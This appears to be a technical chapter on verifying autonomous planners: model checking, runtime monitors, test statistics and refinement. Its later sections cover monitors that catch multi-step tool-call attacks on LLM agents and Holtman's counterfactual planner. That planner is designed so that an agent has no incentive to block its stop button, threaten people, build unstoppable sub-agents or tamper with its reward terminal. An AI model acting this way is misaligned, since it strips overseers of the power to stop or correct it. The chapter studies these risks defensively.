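A model checker is a program that takes a temporal formula and a description of a system, and examines every run the description allows. If a run violates the formula, the model checker stops and prints that run. The specification must supply the possible starting states, the transition function and the requirement.

The more ambitious rule for the corridor robot sends it through the corridor if the camera shows an empty shared cell at the start, and round the bypass otherwise. People may enter or leave the cell at every step, so each move has two possible results, which gives $2^5=32$ possible runs through the corridor and $2^7=128$ round the bypass. These 160 runs pass through only 26 states between them, so the model checker doesn't have to follow each run separately. One of the states is $(c_3,5,1)$, in which the robot and a person are both in the shared cell. The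 model checker would print a run that leads there, in which the cell is empty when the robot sets off and somebody steps into it on the third move. It would find no violation for the rule that always takes the bypass.

Each additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, and a position in metres has infinitely many possible values. Engineers therefore usually check a simplified model, and the result applies to the real system only if the simplification left out nothing that matters. Program model checking removes one layer of simplification by working on the program itself, though engineers still have to model everything outside it. Java PathFinder, a NASA tool, runs a Java program in a special virtual machine and, wherever several things could happen next, goes back and tries each of them. This can take hours where ordinary model checking takes seconds. An extension called Agent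 JPF handles agents that store explicit beliefs and goals. A belief here is an entry in the program's memory, which may be false.

### The robot that simulates consequences

Engineers have put one robot that plans by simulation through both physical trials and model checking. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, describe the robot from earlier that may collide with a person to stop them falling into a hole. In their example it has four possible actions, and its simulator leads to these danger scores, where 0 is safe, 4 is a low-speed collision and 10 is a fall into the hole:

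| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action least dangerous for the person, which here is moving ahead right.

For the trials, Winfield and colleagues marked out a virtual hole 60 cm square in an arena of 220 by 180 cm. A second robot played the person. It steered away from obstacles but could not detect the hole, so the first robot could save it by getting in its way. When alone, the first robot avoided the hole in every run, even though the direct line to its goal went through it. With one "person" present, the first robot rescued it every time.

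When two "people", played by robots, headed for the hole from equal distances, the rescuing robot saved at least one in about 58% of 33 runs and both in 9%. In one run illustrated in the paper, the simulations gave the rescuer no reason to prefer either, so it tried to reach both and saved neither. Noise often broke the tie. The robots never started at exactly the same place and time, so the danger to one "person" sometimes showed up first, and the rescuer went to that one.

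These trials tested the robot against an informal aim. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Alan Winfield set out to prove something about its decisions. They rewrote the decision-making part as a small program with two steps. The first simulates every available action and attaches the predicted outcomes to it. The second filters the actions for one type of actor at a time, in order of priority. If $A_0$ is the set of available actions and $D_i(a)$ is the total danger that the simulator predicts for the $i$th type of actor after action $a$, then

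$$A_i=\{a\in A_{i-1}:\ D_i(a)\le D_i(a')\ \text{for every } a'\in A_{i-1}\}$$

The robot filters its possible actions first for danger to people, then for danger to itself. In the example above, only "ahead right" passes the first filter, so the danger to the robot makes no difference. If several actions pass both filters, the robot takes the one that brings it closest to its goal.

The robot in the arena instead gave each action a weighted sum of several scores, including closeness to the goal and danger to each actor, and took the action with the highest total. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes the verification as converting this metric-based evaluation into logical reasoning about who suffers and how badly, so the proofs concern the new program rather than the one the robot ran. With the filter, no gain for the robot can outweigh danger to a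 person. A weighted sum has this property only if the designers choose suitable weights, and Dennis, Fisher and Winfield report that the weights used in the arena were suitable.

Agent JPF also needed a finite world to explore. This was a 5-by-5 grid with a hole in the middle and two people, each of whom had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step. The robot could move to any square in a single step. Agent JPF proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that the people never fall into the hole, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the person in danger, and the robot can't get past it in a straight line.

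The team then proved a weaker property for each person $h$, where $B$ means "the robot believes":

$$\Box\big(B\,\mathrm{danger}(h)\wedge B\,\mathrm{path}(h)\ \to\ \Box\neg B\,\mathrm{fallen}(h)\big)$$

If the robot believes that someone is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that they have fallen into the hole. The team had not necessarily expected this property to hold for both people, since the robot would have to choose between them if both moved towards the hole at once. It held because, whenever both did so, the hole lay between the robot and the second person. The robot then had no safe path to that person, so the property's condition was not met.

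They also exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. In the grid, the first person never falls in, and the second falls in with probability 0.71875. This is mostly due to the robot's first move. It can't detect that anyone is in danger until they have moved, and by then it has gone to a far corner, the safe square nearest its goal. Choosing at random among the equally good squares would have changed the result.

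The robot in the grid always saves at least one person, and saves both about 28% of the time. In the arena, the real robot saved neither in about 14 of the 33 runs. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield attribute the difference mainly to the crudeness of the grid, where the robot can cross the whole space in one step, and also to the people, who moved at random in the grid but steadily in the arena. The real robot was sometimes too slow, which cannot happen in the grid. Because the grid has no counterpart for some things that happened in the arena, there is no simulation relation of the kind that would let the rescue results carry over to the arena.

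Another set of proofs didn't depend on the grid. The team isolated the decision-making program and gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four predicted outcomes: a person falls into the hole, the robot falls into the hole, a person is in a collision, or the robot is in a collision. Agent JPF checked all $2^{16}=65{,}536$ cases. This proved that if the program selects an action predicted to let a person fall in, every other action has the same prediction. It also proved that if the selected action is predicted to send the robot into the hole, every alternative is predicted either to do the same or to harm a person.

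These results show that the program applies its priorities correctly to the simulator's predictions, but they cover at most one outcome of each kind per action. The program adds up the danger to everyone of the same type. With the scores from the table, three people in minor collisions count as 12 and one person in the hole counts as 10. The program would let the one person fall in to avoid the three collisions, so the first proved property would be false in a larger crowd. Some people might defend that choice, but the designers probably didn't intend it.

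The robot also simulates only one action ahead, so it can't recognise that an action will leave it with only bad options. The model treats an outcome as equally bad in every context. The designers choose the priorities, and the proofs don't show that those priorities are right. One way to examine them is the ethical Turing test, which compares a machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes this test in its review of earlier work.

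A follow-up paper, *On Proactive, Transparent, and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), brought the proof closer to the code that runs the robot. Bremner and colleagues wrote the robot's ethical rules in a Python library and built a translator that turns the same code into a model for Agent JPF. They used the code to control real robots and verified that it obeys Asimov's three laws of robotics, which they chose as a simple, familiar test case rather than a serious code of ethics. Because the real world is unpredictable, they claim to prove only that the agent chose an action for the right reasons, not that the action turned out well.

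### Satellites with an external planner

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) gives the general method behind these proofs, which is to check the part of a system that makes decisions separately from the part that handles physics. The safety requirement $\Box\neg\mathrm{bad}$, that nothing bad ever happens, then becomes $\Box B\neg\mathrm{bad}$, which requires only that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. The corridor robot with no people in its simulator would pass this check, because it never believes it is sharing the cell with anyone.

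Their largest example is a group of satellites in low Earth orbit. A ground station can communicate with each one for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so the satellites have to handle many problems on their own. Each satellite has thrusters along three axes, with two fuel lines per thruster, and has to take up an assigned position in a formation. The decision-making agent requests a manoeuvre plan from a separate component, has the satellite carry it out, and switches fuel lines if a thruster fails.

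Dennis and colleagues replaced everything outside the agent with random inputs. After each of the agent's actions, any combination of a chosen set of reports could arrive, for example that the satellite had reached its position or that a thruster had broken. Agent JPF explored them all. Some of the properties they proved are:

| Property of the agent | Conditions | States | Time |
|---|---|---:|---:|
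| It eventually believes that it is holding its position | Plans arrive and work; no thruster breaks | 33 | 10 s |
| It eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | Planning succeeds; any thruster may break | 16,609 | 1 h 19 min |
| It eventually believes that it is holding its position | Plans arrive and work; only one thruster may break, and switching fuel lines fixes it | 2,890 | 7 min |
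| The leader never believes that it has given the same position to two satellites | No thruster breaks | 1,563 | 11 min |

The third property covers a single thruster because including the other two made the problem too large.

The team had already tested the software on physical models of the satellites and in simulation, where they used a program called a "gremlin" to introduce hardware failures. Model checking still found errors in cases where information changed quickly. For instance, the agent didn't handle a report of a newly broken thruster that arrived after it had abandoned the manoeuvre, or a thruster that broke again after a successful repair. A tester could have staged either sequence, but only after thinking of it. The engineers added new plans to deal with these cases.

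Two of the conditions in the table concern the component that calculates the plans:

$$\Box(\text{request a plan}\to\Diamond B\,\text{have a plan})\qquad \Box(\text{execute the plan}\to\Diamond B\,\text{in position})$$

Together, these two formulas assume that the external planner always returns a plan and that its plans always work. In a system that plans by simulation, most of what could go wrong would break one of these assumptions, so the proof doesn't cover it. An agent with the same proof would follow a plan through an occupied shared cell as reliably as a plan round the bypass. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge this. They argue that a detailed model of the world would contain similar assumptions, hidden from users, and that it is better to state them in the theorem. They also concede that probably nobody could guarantee that every plan will work, and suggest combining the proof with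 estimates of how often plans do.

In their cruise-control example, another research group had already supplied the missing part by proving that cars which follow a certain formula for safe distances never collide. Dennis and colleagues proved that their agent accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. Together, the two results rule out such collisions if the physical assumptions of the first proof are true and the car calculates the distance correctly.

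### Aircraft in a model checker and a flight simulator

In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues checked a program that makes the pilot's high-level decisions, such as when to taxi and when to avoid another aircraft. The program receives its routes from a separate planner. They based some of their 23 properties on the British Rules of the Air and others on interviews with experts about good airmanship.

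Many of the properties rely on the planner to behave correctly. For instance, when two aircraft approach each other head on, the rules require each to turn right. The formal version requires only that if the program believes there is an intruder, it eventually switches to its emergency avoidance phase. The team considers this adequate because the planner will then produce a route to the right. But the program would satisfy the same formula if the planner produced a route to the left. The team also used this formula for two other rules, including a duty to take "all possible measures" to avoid a collision.

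Checking the rule that an aircraft must stay at least 500 feet from others requires actual distances, so Webster and colleagues built a more detailed model. In it, an intruder flies straight at the aircraft, whose sensor detects the intruder at 20,000 feet. They also reduced the sensor's range to about 16,700 feet in one-metre steps, and the rule held in all 1,001 cases.

The team then compared the model with a high-fidelity flight simulator. At the full sensor range, the smallest distance between the aircraft was 1,129 feet in the model but 820 feet in the flight simulator. Aircraft heading could change instantly in the model but changed gradually in the flight simulator. After the team added a turn rate of 0.83 degrees per second, the smallest distance in the model fell to 929 feet. They checked all the sensor ranges again, and the rule still held.

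The remaining error of 109 feet is in the unsafe direction. It doesn't matter when the rule requires 500 feet, but if the rule required 900 feet, the corrected model would satisfy it while the aircraft in the flight simulator would break it. The flight simulator is also a model, and the comparison covered only one manoeuvre.

A more detailed model can make the check of a program less thorough. Suppose the program's only input is a yes-or-no signal that reports an intruder. The model checker can try both values at every step, which covers every possible intruder. In a detailed model where no aircraft approaches head on, the signal never comes on, so the model checker never examines the code that responds to it. Webster and colleagues therefore recommend using several models with different levels of detail.

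Model checking also found a bug that the simulated flights had missed. One property requires the program to delete each fuel reading eventually, so that old readings don't build up. The model checker found a run in which the aircraft had landed and the program still held a reading. The program received fuel readings at three points in a flight but deleted them at only two. With two contradictory readings in memory, it could have approved a route that the aircraft didn't have enough fuel to fly. The simulated flights always started with plenty of fuel, so the mistake had no visible effect. The engineers added one instruction to delete the reading, and the new version passed a check that took about two hours.

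### Monitors and margins

A model checker needs a description of the system or access to its code, but a monitor needs only a trace and the requirement. Engineers can therefore use a monitor with any kind of planner, including one with a learned simulator. They run the system in a test simulator or in the real world, record what happens, and use the monitor to evaluate the formula on that record. The result applies only to that run. For the corridor robot, the record of who was in the shared cell should come from a separate source if possible, because a log of the robot's beliefs will contain any mistakes in those beliefs.

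A monitor can also measure how close a run came to violating the requirement. Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 m from people, and the distance readings in one run are 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6 m. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 m. The requirement has to hold at every moment, so the margin for the whole run is the smallest of these:

$$\rho=\min_t\,(d_t-0.5)=\min(0.7,\ 0.3,\ 0.1)=0.1\text{ m}$$

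A positive margin means the readings satisfy the requirement, and a negative one means they violate it. To compute the margin of a compound formula, the monitor takes the smallest margin for "always" and "and", because everything has to hold, and the largest for "eventually" and "or", because one success is enough. A formula that combines distances with battery charge needs a common scale, since otherwise the smallest margin may only reflect the choice of units.

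The margin also shows how much measurement error the verdict can tolerate. If each reading is accurate to within 0.1 m, the robot was at least 0.5 m away at all three moments, but it might have come closer in between. Suppose the readings are half a second apart and the distance can change by up to 1 m per second. Between the readings of 0.8 and 0.6 m, the distance could have dropped to 0.45 m and risen again, which would violate the requirement. The engineers would need more frequent readings or a larger minimum margin.

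Margins make it easier to search for failures. Suppose engineers vary the moment at which a simulated pedestrian starts walking, and the margins are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 m for starts after 0, 2 and 4 seconds. The margin falls by 0.2 m for each second of delay, so the engineers would try 5 seconds next and expect a failure. A monitor that reported only pass or fail would have reported three passes, which would not help them choose the next test. When there are many quantities to vary, such as the speeds and paths of several pedestrians, an optimisation program can do the search. It runs a scenario, calculates the margin, changes the scenario in a direction that seems to reduce the margin, and repeats until the margin is negative or time runs out.

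The search may settle on a scenario that is worse than its neighbours and miss a failure elsewhere, so finding no failure doesn't prove that none exists. It also needs a quantity that changes gradually. The corridor robot's $h$ is either 0 or 1, so a near miss gets the same value as an empty corridor, and the engineers would do better to measure the distance to the nearest person. Because the search selects the worst of many simulated runs, it tends to pick runs where the test simulator is wrong, just as a planner that selects the best plan tends to pick plans where its own simulator is wrong. Engineers should therefore reproduce an important failure in a better simulator or on the real robot before they redesign anything. They can tolerate some false failures, though, because these only waste time, whereas a planner that exploits an error acts on it.

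### How many runs are enough

Engineers often want to know how frequently a system fails, not just whether it can. If it fails with probability $p$ on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To support the claim that $p$ is below 0.001 with 95% confidence, they need enough runs that a system with a failure rate of 0.001 would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

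$$(1-0.001)^n\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 2{,}994.2$$

They therefore need 2,995 runs without a failure. As a rule of thumb, the number needed is about 3 divided by the target failure rate, so a target of one in a million needs about three million runs. A clean record over 33 runs, the number in the arena trials with two "people", would only support a claim that the failure rate is below about 9%.

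If the engineers want to allow one failure, they must decide so in advance and plan for 4,742 runs. A team that plans for 2,995 runs and adds more after a failure has given the system an extra chance to pass, so the 5% limit no longer holds. The same problem arises if they test many versions. Of 20 versions that each fail once in a thousand runs, about one will pass by luck. Every change to the planner may also invalidate the earlier runs.

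The result applies only to the distribution of situations from which the engineers drew the runs. Suppose the corridor robot fails whenever someone is in the shared cell, and the engineers test it at night, when that happens on one arrival in 10,000. The robot has about a 74% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. In the daytime, someone is there on 2% of arrivals, so the robot fails at 20 times the supposed limit of 0.001. If the engineers can bound the total variation distance between the distributions of situations in the test and in service, they can add that bound to the limit from the test to get a limit on the failure rate in service. If the bound is 0.02, a failure rate below 0.001 in the test supports only a rate below 0.021 in service. Errors in the test simulator add uncertainty.

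Runs may also fail to be independent. If engineers repeat ten scenarios 300 times each and the planner always acts the same way in a given scenario, the 3,000 runs contain only ten different results. Runs from a search for small margins aren't independent samples either, because engineers selected them for being dangerous. A team that wants both a list of failures and an estimate of their frequency needs two separate sets of runs.

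### Checks before and during execution

Engineers can also have the system check its plans at run time. Before execution, a program can simulate a plan and evaluate the requirement on the result, just as the verified validators check a classical plan against its problem file. During execution, a monitor can read the real trace and raise an alarm or block the next action. It can check the domain assumptions as well as the requirement. For example, if the corridor robot uses two units of charge on one move, the proof that it can complete the bypass no longer applies, even though the robot hasn't yet broken any requirement.

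A check of only the next action may come too late. Suppose a program blocks any move that could put the corridor robot in the shared cell with a person. Someone may step in at any moment, so the program has to block every move into that cell. If it lets the robot enter the corridor and stops it at $c_2$, nobody gets hurt, but the robot no longer has enough charge to take the bypass, and the delivery fails. To satisfy both halves of the requirement, the program has to block the first move into the corridor. The robot that simulates consequences has the same limitation, since it predicts the result of only one action at a time.

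Language-model agents raise this problem more strongly, because a sequence of permissible actions can add up to a violation. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that organises medical evacuation flights. In four tool calls, the agent requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list and sends the aircraft across. A protected flight may cross the line, and the cargo field still contains "cargo". But the free-text description now mentions ammunition, and an aircraft that carries ammunition may not use the medical marking. To detect the violation, a program has to keep a record of the marking, track the aircraft's position and analyse the description.

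Kekatos and colleagues split each rule into three parts and give each part its own monitor. The spatial monitor uses a graph of places and computer systems to work out where an aircraft may go and where a patient's record could end up. The temporal monitor checks what has happened so far, for example whether a launch had clearance within a set period beforehand. Rules about the past suit a program that has to approve or refuse a call immediately, because it can't wait to see whether something eventually happens. The third monitor checks the content of text.

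When the agent proposes a call, the framework first applies it to a copy of its model of the situation. The monitors evaluate the result, and the framework combines their verdicts. A verdict can be definite or only presumptive, so that a text classifier's prediction alone can't produce a definite refusal. The framework carries out the call only if the combined verdict permits it, and otherwise the real state stays unchanged. When the framework refuses a call, it reports the rule behind the refusal.

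Small details of the recording can change the verdict. One call may make several facts true at once, such as a record moving and a channel opening. If the framework sent these one after another to a monitor that advances time with each event, every time limit would stretch unnoticed, so it records all the facts from one call at the same moment.

Kekatos and colleagues evaluated the framework in three simulated domains: medical evacuation, military supply under threat, and a civil application. With all three monitors and a cautious blocking policy, no attack succeeded and no false alarms occurred. Each check took microseconds. A substantial share of the attacks succeeded when they used any one or two of the monitors. This supports their criticism of tools such as AgentSpec and Progent, which check calls one at a time. They cite earlier work in which attacks spread over several calls succeeded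 against leading models more than 90% of the time.

In another experiment, a planner that ignored the rules reached a forbidden state in most missions without the framework and in none with it. After a refusal, the planner still found a permissible way to finish in four cases out of five. In the remaining cases, refusal could do harm, since a refused evacuation flight may leave a patient without treatment. The absence of false alarms also calls for the same caution as any run of successes, because 100 lawful missions without one would only support a false-alarm rate below about 3%, and only for missions like those in the test.

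The framework sits between the agent and its tools, so it doesn't depend on the agent's own account of its actions. This makes it useful for a language model that its users can't inspect or retrain. But it checks each call against its own model of the situation, which can also be wrong. Kekatos and colleagues note that the protection fails if the framework doesn't cover all the tools or if someone can forge the evidence that the monitors read. For example, if a false cargo description reaches the text monitor, the framework will let the aircraft cross.

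## Using the specification to design the planner

All of these checks need a finished planner, or at least a model of one. Engineers can also use the specification earlier, to work out what the planner should look like. They start with a very abstract design and add detail in steps. A step is a refinement if the new design keeps the required properties of the old one, and engineers usually establish this by comparing traces. If $\mathrm{tr}(D)$ is the set of traces that a design $D$ can produce, then $D_2$ refines $D_1$ when

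$$\mathrm{tr}(D_2)\subseteq \mathrm{tr}(D_1)$$

If every trace of $D_1$ meets the requirement, every trace of $D_2$ does too, so nobody has to prove the requirement again after each step.

### Dividing the planner into four parts

The most abstract design for the corridor robot is a planning function that takes the observations so far and returns any action after which the robot can still guarantee meeting $R$. At the start, the function can return only the move to $d_1$, because a move into the corridor would commit the robot to the shared cell.

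This design says nothing about how to find such an action. A planner that works by simulation divides the job into state estimation, prediction, scoring and search. Engineers can give each part an assumption, which is what it may rely on, and a guarantee, which is what it must deliver if the assumption is true:

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| State estimation | The sensors work as $K_4$ describes, and the predictions are complete | The set $B$ of states it considers possible includes the real state |
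| Prediction | Moves and people behave as $K_2$ and $K_3$ describe | The set $F(x,a)$ of predicted next states includes every state that can really follow |
| Scoring | It receives a whole predicted run | The cost is finite only if the run satisfies $R$ |
| Search | The other three parts answer its queries | It returns a plan only if every predicted run of that plan, from every state in $B$, has a finite cost |

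Together the guarantees imply the requirement, by the same argument as for Goodwin's sound agent. If the robot carries out a plan that the search returned, the real run is one of the predicted runs. All of the predicted runs have finite costs, so they satisfy $R$.

State estimation relies on prediction, and prediction is useful only from the right states, so the argument might seem circular. It isn't, because each estimate depends only on earlier ones. After action $a_t$ and observation $o_{t+1}$, the new set of possible states is

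$$B_{t+1}=\{x' : x'\in F(x,a_t)\text{ for some } x\in B_t,\ \text{and } \mathrm{Obs}(x')=o_{t+1}\}$$

$B_0$ comes from the sensors alone and includes the real state. If $B_t$ includes the real state, then $F$ predicts the real next state among others, and the real observation cannot rule it out. So $B_{t+1}$ includes the real state. On the bypass, where the camera cannot see the shared cell, $B$ always contains two states, one with a person in the cell and one without.

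The engineers also need the search to be complete, because otherwise it might never return a plan. Half of the predicted runs through the corridor put the robot and a person in the shared cell together and have infinite cost, while every predicted run of the bypass has finite cost. No other plan of up to 7 moves reaches the destination without using the shared cell, so a complete search returns the bypass. The robot can replan after each move without losing the guarantee, because the rest of the old plan still works from every state in the new $B$.

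This division lets people build and replace the parts separately. Suppose a team replaces the hand-written simulator with one trained on a month of recordings in which people always stepped out of the robot's way. The new simulator predicts an empty cell on every arrival. An engineer can compare these predictions with $K_3$ and see that they break the prediction guarantee, without running the robot or looking at the other three parts.

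Few learned simulators can be guaranteed to include every possible event, but when a requirement allows some probability of failure, engineers can divide that allowance among the parts of the system. Suppose the robot must succeed on 95% of its trips. The estimate of the starting state may be wrong on 1% of trips, and the predictions may be off by 0.5 percentage points per move, or 2.5 points over the corridor's 5 moves. That leaves 1.5% for failures that the simulator predicts. If it predicts that someone will be in the shared cell on 2% of arrivals, the planner has to reject the corridor. With a better simulator, whose error is 0.4 points per move, the total would be exactly 5%, and the planner could accept the corridor. Engineers can therefore calculate the accuracy they need before they train the simulator.

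### When adding a goal breaks a refinement

Designers often describe an agent in two layers, one for what it can do and another for what it should try to achieve. In *A Refinement Framework for Autonomous Agents*, Li and Smith found that ordinary refinement does not work for these descriptions unless the designer checks an extra condition.

Li and Smith write their agents in an extension of Object-Z, a relative of the notation Z. Each agent has a module $M$, which contains its variables and actions, and a list of temporal logic goals in order of priority. The agent with module $M$ and the single goal $\Phi$ is written $M\star\Phi$. This agent avoids any choice that would make $\Phi$ unachievable when a better choice is available. But inputs from the environment may make $\Phi$ unachievable whatever the agent does. In that case, an agent turns to its next goal. If it has none, it may take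 any action its module allows, which Li and Smith call "unmotivated behaviour".

Their example is an agent that drives a car, with the goal that the travel time of its current route never increases. Suppose its route takes 40 minutes. If the navigation device reports that this route now takes 45 minutes and another takes 35, the agent has to switch. If the device instead reports 50 minutes for the current route and 45 for the other, both violate the goal, so the agent may take either. If the designer adds a second goal, to take the fastest available route, the agent has to choose the 45-minute route.

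Adding a goal to a fixed module is always a refinement, since it only removes traces. The trouble starts when a designer refines the module underneath the goal. Suppose the corridor robot's module $M_1$ allows both routes, and the goal $\Phi$ is to reach the destination without entering the shared cell. A colleague simplifies the module to $M_2$, which allows only the corridor. Ignoring the idle runs that the framework also permits, the traces are:

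$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{tr}(M_1)&=\{\text{corridor},\text{bypass}\} &\qquad \mathrm{tr}(M_2)&=\{\text{corridor}\}\\
\mathrm{tr}(M_1\star\Phi)&=\{\text{bypass}\} &\qquad \mathrm{tr}(M_2\star\Phi)&=\{\text{corridor}\}
\end{aligned}$$

$M_2$ refines $M_1$, because its only trace is one that $M_1$ allows. But $M_2\star\Phi$ does not refine $M_1\star\Phi$, because with the goal $\Phi$, the original robot always takes the bypass and the refined one always takes the corridor.

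This happens because a goal rules out a trace only when the agent could have done better. Ordinary refinement lets designers remove any option, including the one that made the others unacceptable. Once they remove the bypass, the goal no longer rules out the corridor, because the robot has no other option.

The extra condition prevents this. Let $U_M(s,i)$ mean that, in module $M$, the goal has become unachievable on trace $s$ at step $i$ because of the starting state or the environment's inputs, and not because of the agent's choices. For every trace $t$ of $M_2$ and the corresponding trace $s$ of $M_1$, the designer has to prove that

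$$U_{M_2}(t,i)\Rightarrow U_{M_1}(s,i)\quad\text{for every step } i$$

Under this condition, the new module may leave the agent unable to achieve its goal only where the old one did. The corridor-only module fails at the first step because its robot can't achieve the goal from the start, whereas the original robot could. A module that allows only the bypass satisfies the condition. Designers can therefore check the modules first, without any goals, and then check this condition for each goal.

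Li and Smith add beliefs about the environment in a longer version of the work, *Refining autonomous agents with declarative beliefs and desires*, and find the same problem. Suppose the goal is now to deliver without meeting anyone in the shared cell. A robot that believes someone will be there takes the bypass if it can, but a corridor-only robot with the same belief still takes the corridor. The designer therefore has to show that whenever the belief makes the original agent reject a path as irrational, it makes the refined agent reject the corresponding path too.

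A belief can also lead the agent to pass up a real improvement. In the driving example, the agent believes that route R1 will never be slower than whatever route it is on. It stays on R1 at 35 minutes even though R2 would take 30, because R1 guarantees that its travel time won't increase and R2 does not. If the device contradicts the belief, the agent replaces it by a rule the designer supplied. If the rule doesn't cover the situation, the agent assumes nothing about the environment.

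Li and Smith prove that extending this rule to more situations refines the agent. But the proof doesn't require the new beliefs to be true, so a rule that gives the agent a false belief in every situation counts as a refinement of a rule that covers only a few. Refinement makes the agent's behaviour more definite, but whether the behaviour is also better depends on how well the beliefs match the world.

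Their definition also matters for safety, because it makes a choice acceptable if the goal is achievable when the environment cooperates. If the corridor robot's goal were its full requirement $R$ and the module allowed both routes, the robot could enter the corridor, because people might keep out of the way. If somebody then stepped into the shared cell just as the robot arrived, the environment would have made the goal unachievable, and the collision would count as unmotivated behaviour, which conforms to the specification. Designers using this framework should therefore put safety rules in the module, as conditions on actions, and use goals only for what the agent should try to achieve.

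### A planner with a deliberately false model

In the designs so far, the planner's model should match the world as closely as possible, or at least include everything that can happen. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes planners whose models are deliberately inaccurate. The paper concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), hypothetical systems that match or exceed people at general problem-solving, but the construction also works for simple planners.

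Holtman starts by noting that the same mathematical model can serve as a theory or as a specification. He describes a game in which a player throws two dice and adds the numbers. If the player throws two ones and records a score of 12, this observation refutes the model if it is a theory of the game, but shows that the player made a mistake if it is a specification.

He then uses two diagrams to describe an agent. The agent takes its actual actions in the learning world, which may be the real world. At each step it observes a state $s$, takes an action, and adds what happened to a record $o$. A learning system $\mathcal L$ uses this record to produce a function $L=\mathcal L(o)$ that approximates the real transition function $T$. At every step the agent also builds a new planning world, which exists only inside its computer. The planning world starts from the current state, uses $L$ to predict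 the result of each action, and adds up a reward $r$.

An agent definition connects the two. For an ordinary planner it is

$$\pi(o,s)=\pi^*_p(s),\qquad \pi^*_p=\arg\max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

where the expectation is over runs of the planning world under policy $\pi'$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The definition states which action the agent's computer must output for every record and state it may receive. It does not say how to compute that action. If the real transition function is left open, the definition is a specification of the computer's inputs and outputs in any environment. If an engineer fills in the transition function and everything else, the definition becomes a program that can simulate the agent. Since exact optimisation is usually impractical, Holtman also defines a version in which the policy only has to be reasonably good.

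The emergency stop adds a mode $m$ to the learning world, which is either "go" or "stop":

$$\pi(o,s,m)=\begin{cases}\pi^*_p(s) & \text{if } m=\text{go}\\ \text{do nothing} & \text{if } m=\text{stop}\end{cases}$$

When somebody presses the button, $m$ changes to "stop" and stays there. The same happens if the agent has run for longer than a set time or if its expected total reward exceeds a set limit. The reward limit is meant to catch an agent that is gaining power too quickly for people to react.

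The planning world has no $m$ in it. People in the planning world may press the button, but the simulated agent carries on as before. To see why this matters, suppose a robot earns 1 point per delivery and has time for 10 deliveries. It predicts that someone will press the button after the second, and it could use the time of one delivery to block the button. The planner would predict these totals:

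| Robot's choice | Planning world with a working button | Planning world without one |
|---|---:|---:|
| Leave the button alone | 2 | 10 |
| Block the button first | 9 | 9 |

With an accurate planning world, the robot blocks the button. In the false planning world, blocking the button means one fewer delivery and has no benefit, so the robot leaves the button alone. In the real building, the robot then makes two deliveries and stops when someone presses the button.

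Holtman distinguishes the real agent from the simulated agent in the planning world. Only the simulated agent maximises the reward, and nothing in its world ever stops it. The real agent does what the simulated one would do, unless the real agent is in stop mode. Holtman rejects the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would realise that the button reduces its reward and find a way to remove it, because this objection treats the two agents as one.

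### Telling a design choice from a fault

This robot predicted 10 deliveries and made 2. The agent definition shows that the mismatch is intentional, since it requires $L$ to approximate the real transition function and the planning world to leave out the mode. An error this large would ordinarily be a reason for an engineer to correct the model, but if the planning world predicted the effect of the button, the robot would gain 7 points by blocking the button.

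The same mismatch can arise by accident. Suppose another robot has a button that cuts the power to its wheels, and nobody pressed it while the simulator was learning. As with Holtman's robot, the simulator predicts that the robot will keep moving after a press, and the robot leaves the button alone. After a few presses, however, the simulator learns that the wheels stop, and the planner then has a reason to block the button. Holtman's robot doesn't change in this way, because its button replaces the robot's commands with "do nothing". The function $L$ predicts what follows from each command, and this is the same whether or not anyone has pressed the button. An engineer with only a log of predictions and outcomes might be unable to tell the two robots apart until one of them started blocking its button.

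The safety result therefore depends on $L$ accurately predicting what would follow from every action in every state, including actions the agent never took. Holtman points out that a learned function could match all the recorded data while ignoring the action it receives. For example, it could contain a simulated copy of the agent's computer and predict that the robot will do whatever that copy commands. If the copy included the stop mechanism, pressing the button would stop the simulated robot, and the incentive to block the button would return. Random exploration and a preference for simple functions make this less likely, but a good score on recorded data doesn't rule it out.

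Even with an accurate $L$, the construction removes only what Holtman calls the direct incentive to prevent a button press. The agent could still interfere with the button for other reasons. In his example, an agent built to make paperclips considers threatening people into helping. The threats would work better if the people could not reach the button, so the agent might block it first. It might also build a second agent to help with its task. The button would not stop this second agent, and since the planning world gives no reward for safety mechanisms, the first agent would have no reason to build any in. Holtman calls the problem of stopping such sub-agents unsolved and says that no technique can reduce the remaining risk to zero.

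Holtman uses the same method to let people correct an agent's reward function while it runs. The agent reads the function from an input terminal. If it can either make 10 paperclips or use the terminal to install a function that gives $10^{10000}$ points per step, an ordinary planner installs the new function. Holtman changes the planning world so that the current function applies to every future step, even if a different one is later entered at the terminal. The agent then gains nothing by tampering, so it makes paperclips. When people enter a new function, the agent uses it in its next planning world.

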